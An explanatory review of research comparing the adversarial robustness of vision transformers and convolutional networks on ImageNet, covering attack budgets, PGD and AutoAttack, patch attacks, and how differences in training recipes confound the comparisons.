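# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks under matched training recipes

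## What is compared, and why does the training recipe matter?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is how well the classifier keeps returning the right label when someone has altered the picture to make it fail. Through the 2010s, nearly all strong image classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process a picture with small local filters. The vision transformer (ViT), which appeared in 2020, adapted a design from language processing. It cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. In 2021, several papers reported that ViTs were harder to fool than CNNs. But the models they compared differed in more than design, and researchers have since tried to find out how much of the advantage remains when ViTs and CNNs have similar size, data and training.

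Most of this work uses ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate set of 50,000 for testing.

### Attacks and budgets

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could simply swap it for another, so the definition of an attack has to include a limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state it this way. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. An adversarial example is any image $z$ with

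$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $d(x,z)$ is a distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255.

A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the network uses the same numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. A value of 2 can only become a value from 0 to 6, since the result must still be a valid image. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

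Changes this small are hard to see, but they add up. Suppose a network's preference for "dog" over "cat" were a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 colour values, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. Pushing each value by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the preference by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 2.4. Choosing each direction at random would typically shift it by about 0.006, because the pushes mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but a coordinated perturbation can still change their output a lot, even at a scale where random noise has little effect.

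The other common norm is $\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet is 3, which is enough to turn nine colour values from 0 to full brightness, a change the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. But changing every value by the full 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1, roughly twice the $\ell_2$ budget. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a model that is robust under one is not necessarily robust under the other.

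To find a coordinated perturbation, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong its answer is. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

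$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. For each colour value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. With a step of 1/255, a red value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124. A fifth step would take it to 125, and the projection returns it to 124. PGD-5 takes five such steps and PGD-100 takes 100. PGD is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and tries it on another.

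Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as a minimum over a maximum. For $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it comes to

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$ and $\epsilon$ the budget. For each batch of images the training program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Standard training leaves out the inner maximum and uses the images as they are. Every PGD step costs another pass forward and backward through the network, so large-scale adversarial training makes do with very few steps, sometimes one. Robustness to the weak attack used in training is then no guarantee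 against a stronger one at test time.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) uses two measures that recur throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack.

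Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. When PGD fails to break an image, a perturbation that breaks it may still exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Croce and Hein traced many inflated figures to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches certainty. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can therefore make the gradient too small for PGD to use, even though it changes none of the model's decisions.

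Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss.
- The same algorithm on a loss that divides score differences by one another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works by random search on the model's output scores.

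AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. One adversarially trained ImageNet model, whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 33.4% at 4/255, scored 31.0% under the first attack alone and 27.6% under all four on a sample of 1,000 images. A PGD score for a transformer is therefore not comparable with an AutoAttack score for a CNN, even at the same perturbation budget.

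### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

The CNN in most of these experiments is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 25 million parameters. Most of its spatial filters cover a window of three by three positions, and each filter slides across the whole image. The network lowers the resolution in stages, so filters in late layers cover a much larger region of the image than filters in early layers. At the end, it averages over all positions and computes one score per class. Between filters, the network applies an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers normally use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. This small difference matters for adversarial training.

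Its usual opponent is DeiT-S, one of the models that Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, introduced. With 22 million parameters it was meant as a counterpart to ResNet-50. The model cuts a 224 × 224 picture into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. A linear layer turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, called a token, and the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, joins the 196 patch tokens, and all 197 pass through twelve identical blocks. The core of each block is self-attention:

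$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each token yields a query, a key and a value (the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$). The dot products of one token's query with all the keys are converted into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. Dividing the products by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps them in a workable range. DeiT-S does this six times in parallel in every block and then applies a small two-layer network to each token separately. After the last block, it predicts the label from the class token alone.

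In a ResNet, a change in one corner of the image needs many layers to affect the features computed at the opposite corner, while in a transformer it can do so in the first block. People had architectural differences like this in mind when they expected the two to respond differently to attack.

DeiT uses the original ViT architecture. Touvron and colleagues made smaller versions of it and changed the training, so some later papers list DeiT-S as ViT-S. They also proposed a variant that learns from a second network and has an extra token, which plain DeiT-S does not have.

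### What goes into a recipe

A training recipe is every choice a developer makes about training except the architecture. It includes the data, how the developer alters or mixes the images (augmentation), the rule for updating the weights (the optimizer), the schedule for the size of the updates (the learning rate schedule), the number of passes through the data (epochs), the methods for reducing overfitting (regularization), and the starting weights. In adversarial training, the recipe also includes the norm, budget and number of steps of the training attack.

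CNNs and transformers were introduced with quite different training recipes. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) compares several of them, including PyTorch's long-standing default for ResNet-50 and the DeiT recipe.

| | Usual CNN recipe | DeiT recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 every 30 epochs | 0.001, cosine decay after 5 warm-up epochs |
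| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Basic augmentation | random crop, horizontal flip | random crop, horizontal flip |
| Heavy augmentation | none | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix, Random Erasing |
| Other regularization | none | label smoothing, stochastic depth, repeated augmentation |
| Clean accuracy of ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.4% |

SGD with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients and applies the same learning rate to every weight. AdamW also keeps a running average but scales the step separately for each weight. Step decay cuts the learning rate at set epochs, whereas cosine decay lowers it smoothly. Weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

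The heavy augmentations include RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotations and colour shifts. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another and splits the label in proportion, and Random Erasing overwrites a rectangle of the image. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and stochastic depth skips layers at random during training. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same image into training together. DeiT uses three copies, so one of its epochs covers only a third of the distinct images, which means that epoch counts are not always comparable between papers.

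Changing only the training recipe can raise clean accuracy by about five percentage points. Wightman and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and searched for better training settings. The original 2015 recipe gives 75.3% on ImageNet, and their best, at 600 epochs, gives 80.4%. The gain is similar for ViT-B, a larger transformer with 86 million parameters. It reached 77.9% when its developers first trained it on ImageNet-1k alone, and 83.1% with the DeiT recipe on the same data and at the same test resolution.

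The gap in clean accuracy between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 depends on how the ResNet-50 is trained. DeiT-S reaches 79.8% after 300 epochs, almost four points more than a ResNet-50 trained with the PyTorch default recipe. A ResNet-50 trained with the 300-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues also reaches 79.8%.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the DeiT recipe canonical for vision transformers and note that modern CNNs also use it, including ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that adopts several features of transformers but has no attention. Two papers from 2026, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* and *TextTeacher*, still train with it, but the first uses a batch size of 256 and the second 1,024. Results from two studies that both report a "DeiT recipe" may therefore not be comparable unless their settings also match.

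### The confound in the 2021 comparisons

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study and could by itself produce the observed difference. If every transformer in an experiment is larger than every CNN, the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of size. Size is a serious possible confound because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. The training recipe is another, if only because it affects clean accuracy, which is the upper limit on robust accuracy.

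Two papers from early 2021 became the reference points. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (Shao et al., 2021) claimed that vision transformers (ViTs) are more robust than CNNs under both white-box and transfer attacks, and attributed this to features that contain less low-level detail. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2021) made the weaker claim that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets across a range of perturbations, given enough pretraining data. It found both families equally vulnerable to PGD.

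Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that neither paper could support a conclusion about architecture. They wrote that these evaluations by default compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and that the models also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

This criticism is fair for the main pairing in Shao and colleagues, who tested publicly released models. That pairing compares a ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection with a ResNet-50 variant trained only on ImageNet-1k. Because the two models differ in size, data and recipe, a gap in robustness between them is very weak evidence about the effect of attention. But the study also included DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters and used no extra data, and two pretrained CNNs, so parts of it were closer to a matched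 comparison than the criticism suggests.

The objection applies less well to Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Their ResNets ranged from 23 million to 965 million parameters and their ViTs from 86 million to 632 million, so the largest model in the study was a CNN. Both families used the same three pretraining datasets. The ResNets and ViTs still came from two separate earlier papers, each with its own training settings. Bai and colleagues partly concede that the objection is weaker here, since elsewhere in their paper they criticize both studies for unequal model sizes but only Shao and colleagues for distinct training frameworks.

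"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which is close in size, and trains both on the same data for the same number of epochs. Under adversarial training, the two were equally robust once ResNet-50 used a smooth activation function. The optimizers and augmentation still differed, but an identical recipe could also favour one architecture. When Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-B, their 86-million-parameter model, with SGD instead of AdamW, clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. They kept the other settings fixed, so a retuned SGD run might have lost less. The drop still gives some support to Shao and colleagues, who defended leaving each architecture its own recipe.

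Wightman and colleagues note that accuracy depends jointly on the architecture and the training procedure, and that the best procedure for one architecture need not be the best for another. A shared procedure can therefore favour one side. Ideally, each architecture would be trained with its own best recipe, but an exhaustive search for it is impractical. Experimenters can instead use the same recipe for every model, which may suit only one of them, or tune each model separately, which risks tuning one more thoroughly. "Matched" can mean either approach, and a result obtained with one may not appear with the other.

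## Do the architectures differ without adversarial training?

Early claims that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks were only about models with standard training. Without adversarial training, neither architecture withstands an attack at the usual perturbation budget. The two differ only under weaker attacks, which either change every pixel very slightly or replace a small part of the image, and the results differ between these two types of attack.

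### Very small changes to the whole picture

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs each. ResNet-50 used the usual CNN recipe, with SGD and step decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, a cosine schedule, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They left out the full DeiT recipe's Random Erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation, which would have over-regularized such a short run. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, both fell to 0.

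A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, or one sixteenth of the usual budget. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would erase the perturbation, because rounding to whole numbers would restore every original value. So the test measures how close ordinary images lie to a network's decision boundaries, but has little bearing on any realistic threat. Still, whole-image attacks can distinguish between models with standard training only at budgets of roughly this size.

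In Bai and colleagues' test, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 4.3 points, but the two were trained with different optimizers, schedules and augmentation. The recipe could matter a great deal. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack at the same budget of 0.001 on the officially released weights of both architectures, using 2,500 test images. DeiT-S kept 51.9% and ResNet-50 kept 25.4%, a lead of 26.5 points. The released DeiT-S was trained with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe, and it scored 30 points higher than Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S, about seven times the gap they found between the architectures. The two groups may have run the attack somewhat differently, but the longer and heavier training could easily explain much of the difference.

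How a study counts errors can also change which architecture looks more robust. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available models in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and conceded that using such models makes it nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture. At a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, PGD-20 succeeded on 86.3% of images against ResNet-50 and 68.3% against a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone. At 0.1/255, the smallest budget, it succeeded more often against the larger ViT-L/16 (44.9%) than against ResNet-50 (35.8%). However, these rates include images that the network misclassified without any attack, which made up 20.8% of the test images for ViT-L/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50. Among images that each network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 30% for ViT-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50,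 so the gap at this budget mostly reflects a difference in clean accuracy.

### RobustART: 49 architectures and one basic recipe

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) came closer to a common recipe and covered far more models. For their benchmark, RobustART, they trained 49 architectures from 15 families on ImageNet-1k. They trained every model in this comparison for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule, a batch size of 512, label smoothing and basic augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), but without RandAugment, MixUp or CutMix. They then ran nine attacks at three strengths each, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255.

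Under AutoAttack, the five most robust models were all transformers:

1. ViTAE-S, a transformer that borrows some features of CNNs
2. ViT-B/32, which cuts the picture into larger patches, 32 pixels on a side
3. DeiT-B
4. ViT-B/16, which has essentially the same design as DeiT-B
5. ViTAE-T, a smaller ViTAE

In a second ranking, an image counted as safe only if no attack at a given strength fooled the model. Transformers again took the first four places, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor sliding filters, came fifth. No CNN made either top five, although four of the five most accurate models on clean images were CNNs. Tang and colleagues concluded that, at comparable size and with aligned training, transformers are more robust to adversarial attack than CNNs.

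The training recipes were not fully aligned. The CNNs used SGD, while the transformers and Mixers used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay, because their training can fail with SGD. When Tang and colleagues switched ResNet-50 and a RegNetX (another standard CNN) to AdamW, robustness fell in most cases. So SGD probably did not hold the ordinary CNNs back, although the researchers tried only one AdamW configuration. But for one version of MobileNetV3, a lightweight CNN, the same switch raised robust accuracy under PGD by about ten points, from 11.4% to 21.6%.

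The shared augmentation also suited one side better. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.6% clean accuracy with it, against 76.3% for ResNet-50. This matters because Tang and colleagues do not report robust accuracy in the usual sense. Their score for an attack is

$$\frac{\text{images classified correctly both with and without the attack}}{\text{images classified correctly without the attack}}.$$

A model that misclassifies a third of the clean images is thus scored on the other two thirds, which are presumably the easier ones.

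The transformers' lead seems to hold when robustness is measured over all test images, not just those the model classifies correctly without an attack. At the smallest budgets, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% against all attacks combined, or 14.8% of all test images. Wide ResNet-101-2, a large CNN, scored 9.6%, so its share of all test images is at most 9.6%. Tang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with heavy augmentation, following the DeiT recipe. This raised its clean accuracy to 75.1% but did not make it more robust, as its combined score fell to 18.7%, or 14.0% of all test images.

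This agrees with their wider finding that data augmentation lowered the combined score in most cases, as did pretraining on ImageNet-21k. It fits less well with the 51.9% that Fu and colleagues measured for the released DeiT-S, which was trained with all the heavy augmentations. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different attacks, scores and model sizes, but their results do not show which part of the DeiT recipe raises or lowers robustness to small perturbations.

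The ranking also depended on the attack. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM, which takes one gradient step of the full allowed size. This reversal should count for little because FGSM is a much weaker attack than AutoAttack.

The ranking also reversed within a single attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the DeiT models beat the ResNeXt models, a family of CNNs related to ResNet, at 0.5/255 and lost to them at 2/255. But models with standard training have almost no robustness left to compare at the larger budget. ViT-B/16 scored 0.06% against all attacks combined at the middle strength. PGD scores in this range can also be misleading. Label smoothing raised a Mixer-B/16's score under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%, but the Mixer-B/16 in the main comparison, also trained with label smoothing, scored only 0.1% against all attacks combined. Some of those attacks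 use other norms, so the 8.3% and 0.1% scores are not directly comparable. Still, the jump looks more like PGD failing, as Croce and Hein described, than like real robustness, and ResNeXt's lead at 2/255 might have the same cause.

Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, raise a different objection to these rankings. Earlier work suggests that CNNs rely more on fine detail and transformers more on coarse structure. Standard gradient attacks may therefore be unfair to CNNs, because much of what they change is fine detail. The researchers used the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (strength) and a phase (position). They built attacks that alter the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels directly, and compared models at equal loss of image quality. When the attacks were strong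 enough to succeed often, transformers did as well as ResNets or better under the pixel attack but worse under the other two. At very faint distortions, most transformers no longer had this disadvantage.

Kim and colleagues used released models whose training recipes were not matched. Most of the transformers also had extra pretraining data, though the trends were similar among models trained only on ImageNet-1k. Their result limits the $\ell_\infty$ rankings to attacks on pixel values but does not overturn them.

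*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study for the view that transformers do not necessarily beat CNNs under standard training. The evidence for transformers is somewhat stronger at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of half a step or less, where they led in both of the partly matched studies, though the margin depends heavily on the recipe.

### Texture patches and the effect of CutMix

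An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that the attacker may fill with anything, leaving the rest unchanged. Bai and colleagues tested their two models with Texture Patch Attack, which comes from *PatchAttack* (2020). The attacker sees only the model's output scores, not its gradients. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a small network chooses a texture from a prepared library, which piece of it to cut out and where to paste that piece. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the scores the target model then gives to the correct class and to the others.

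Bai and colleagues allowed the attacker four patches covering at most 10% of the image. Accuracy fell to 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S, although the two models were equally accurate on clean images. They suspected that data augmentation explained the gap, because DeiT-S had been trained with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and ResNet-50 with none of them. To test this, they trained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three.

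| Model | Heavy augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
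| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone added 29.4 points, slightly more than the original gap. This is probably because CutMix trains the network on objects partly covered by a piece of another picture, and a pasted texture obstructs an object in a similar way.

The last two rows give the closest comparison, since both models were trained with all three augmentations. ResNet-50 reached 48.6% and DeiT-S 47.7%, which is best read as a tie. Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered ResNet-50's result by 9.3 points, and then adding RandAugment raised it by 8.8, so a difference of 0.9 points means little. The two models' optimizers and schedules also still differed.

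Bai and colleagues put more emphasis on the 52.4% that ResNet-50 reached with RandAugment and CutMix, which beats DeiT-S by 4.7 points. But they tried eight settings for ResNet-50 and only one for DeiT-S, and they chose the best ResNet-50 setting by its score under the same attack. DeiT-S might also have improved without MixUp. The same reservation applies to their stronger test with ten patches, where the best ResNet-50 scored 34.5% and DeiT-S 28.9%. The experiment supports the claim that augmentation explains the transformer's apparent advantage against texture patches, but it does not establish that CNNs are better.

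### Patches optimized with gradients

Texture Patch Attack is limited to ready-made textures, but a white-box attacker can compute the gradient for every pixel in the patch and adjust the content until the network fails. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the architectures under this kind of attack and matched them more closely than any other study in this section. They trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-S, following the DeiT recipe, and did the same for a smaller pair, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti. Clean accuracy was 78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-S, and 69.4% for ResNet-18 and 72.2% for DeiT-Ti.

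Each adversarial patch measured 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. The attacker could set these pixels to any value and ran the attack for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers used only images that both models of a pair classified correctly and reported the fooling rate, the share of these images that the attack made the model misclassify.

| Number of adversarial patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
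|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

A single patch fooled DeiT-S twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Successful attacks took an average of 294 steps against DeiT-S and 455 against ResNet-50. When the attacker had to force one particular wrong label, the fooling rates were 24.9% for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

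Both networks were trained with CutMix, so CutMix cannot explain the difference. It also evidently gives DeiT-S little protection against optimized patches. Four optimized patches covering 2% of the picture fooled DeiT-S on every image, whereas the texture attack left it with 47.7% accuracy using four textures that covered up to 10%.

The patch placement in this attack puts DeiT at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues aligned each adversarial patch with one of the 16 × 16-pixel squares into which DeiT cuts its input, which gave the attacker full control of one token. ResNet has no such grid. When they placed the patch at random, so that it usually covered parts of several squares, the fooling rate of DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. This was still higher than the rate for ResNet-50, so alignment probably explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

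Alignment also matters if the attacker moves a finished patch. A patch made for DeiT-S fooled the model on only 0.3% of images after a shift of one pixel, but on 8.4% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lines the patch up with the next square. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this need for precise alignment as a general limitation of earlier patch attacks on transformers.

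Gu and colleagues attribute the weakness to self-attention. Because the attention weights come from a softmax, one very large query-key product can take nearly all the weight. If the attacker can make the key of one token match most queries, that token can dominate the features of the entire picture in a single layer. Several of their experiments support this account:

- They divided the query-key products by a constant greater than one before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. This made DeiT more robust to patches and hardly reduced its clean accuracy.
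- MLP-Mixer also cuts the picture into squares but has no attention. One patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same as ResNet-50.
- Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the CNNs.

In RobustART, Swin models were less robust to whole-image attacks than ViT and DeiT and behaved more like CNNs. Attention across the entire image may therefore help against faint changes spread everywhere but hurt against a strong change in one place. This explanation is plausible, but Swin also differs from DeiT in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

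Fu and colleagues designed an attack specifically for transformers. Patch-Fool first finds the input patch $j$ that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, by computing

$$s_j = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(h,i)},$$

where $a_j^{(h,i)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in attention head $h$. It then changes the pixels of that patch to increase both the classification loss and the attention that the patch attracts. For CNNs, which have no attention weights, the researchers picked the patch with the largest average gradient.

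One experiment left out the attention term and used the ordinary classification loss for both architectures. One patch reduced robust accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, and two patches reduced it to 0.2% and 6.7%. The larger models were nearly tied under one patch, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%.

Patch-Fool compared released models trained with different recipes, so on its own it is weaker evidence about architecture than the matched pairs of Gu and colleagues. DeiT-S was less robust even though the mismatch probably favoured it, since it had been trained with CutMix and the released ResNet-50 had not.

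Fu and colleagues also varied how concentrated the change was. When the attacker could alter only 0.05% of the pixels, about 25, and had to keep them within one patch, DeiT-S kept 69.0% and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. At 0.5% of the pixels, which is nearly a full patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When the attacker spread the same 0.5% over the whole picture, DeiT-S again did better, with 3.6% against 0.2% for ResNet-50.

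The strength of the perturbation had a similar effect. With one patch and a limit of 8/255 per colour value, DeiT-S led 66.8% to 51.2%, but at 128/255 it trailed 14.5% to 24.6%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the density and strength of the perturbation within a patch determine which architecture is more robust.

The part of this conclusion about weak patches may depend on the training recipe. Gu and colleagues also attacked their matched models with one patch whose perturbation was limited to 8/255, and fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. With a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, the rates were 38.7% and 20.9%. So the advantage DeiT-S has under weak patches in Patch-Fool does not appear when ResNet-50 is trained with the DeiT recipe. The two attacks also choose the patch's position differently, which could contribute to the difference in results.

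Ordinary gradient attacks may even understate how vulnerable transformers are to patches. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, write the output of one attention head as $A(X)\,X\,W_V$, where $X$ holds the tokens, $A(X)$ the attention weights and $W_V$ a learned matrix. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_X\big[A(X)\,X\,W_V\big] = \big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,1_X\big]\,W_V,$$

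where $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first part describes how a change in the picture redirects attention, and the second how it alters the content that attention passes on. On a sample image, the first part was typically 20 to 36 times smaller than the second in the first six layers of DeiT-S, because the softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to one and the others close to zero. PGD therefore mostly follows the second part and treats the attention weights as if they were fixed.

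Lovisotto and colleagues instead had the attack increase the query-key products directly, before the softmax flattens them. With this change, a patch covering 0.5% of the image could reduce a ViT's ImageNet accuracy to 0%. Their experiments used patches, but PGD computes gradients the same way when it perturbs a whole image. Some of the transformers' lead at very small budgets could therefore come from attacks that exploit CNNs more fully than transformers. AutoAttack partly protects against this error because one of its four attacks uses no gradients.

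## What did the first matched adversarial-training experiment find?

After standard training, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both had zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. To compare them at that budget, Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs, using PGD-1 with the same budget as the training attack. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that this one-step attack made training only about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

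| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD-5 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

DeiT-S beat the standard ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, by 8.1 points under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack, at almost the same clean accuracy. The gap vanished when Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, which DeiT-S already used. The two models then scored 35.51% and 35.50% under AutoAttack.

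Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, retested the released networks on fewer images and found a slightly larger gap. They ran AutoAttack on the 5,000 test images used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. ResNet-50 classified 35.5% of the images correctly under attack and DeiT-S 36.6%, a difference of 51 images. The two networks are this close only under the type of perturbation used in training, and they differ widely under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

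GELU's advantage over ReLU grew with attack strength, from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 8.0 under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. If GELU had only made the network harder for PGD to attack, AutoAttack should have narrowed the gap.

### What was the same and what was not

| Part of the comparison | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k | yes |
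| Epochs | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Parameters | about 25 million | about 22 million | approximately |
| Training attack | PGD-1 at 4/255 | PGD-1 at 4/255 | yes |
| Activation function | GELU | GELU | yes, after the swap |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW | no |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0005 | no |
| Schedule | divided by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | cosine decay | no |
| Heavy augmentation | none | RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, at rising strength over the first ten epochs | no |

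ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied under different recipes. ResNet-50 kept the usual CNN recipe throughout, while DeiT-S kept a shortened DeiT recipe with a gentler start. Bai and colleagues also tried swapping optimizers and augmentation between the two, but training became unstable or robustness fell. They nevertheless concluded that CNNs can match transformers "if they properly adopt Transformers' training recipes", although ResNet-50 successfully adopted only GELU in the adversarial-training experiment.

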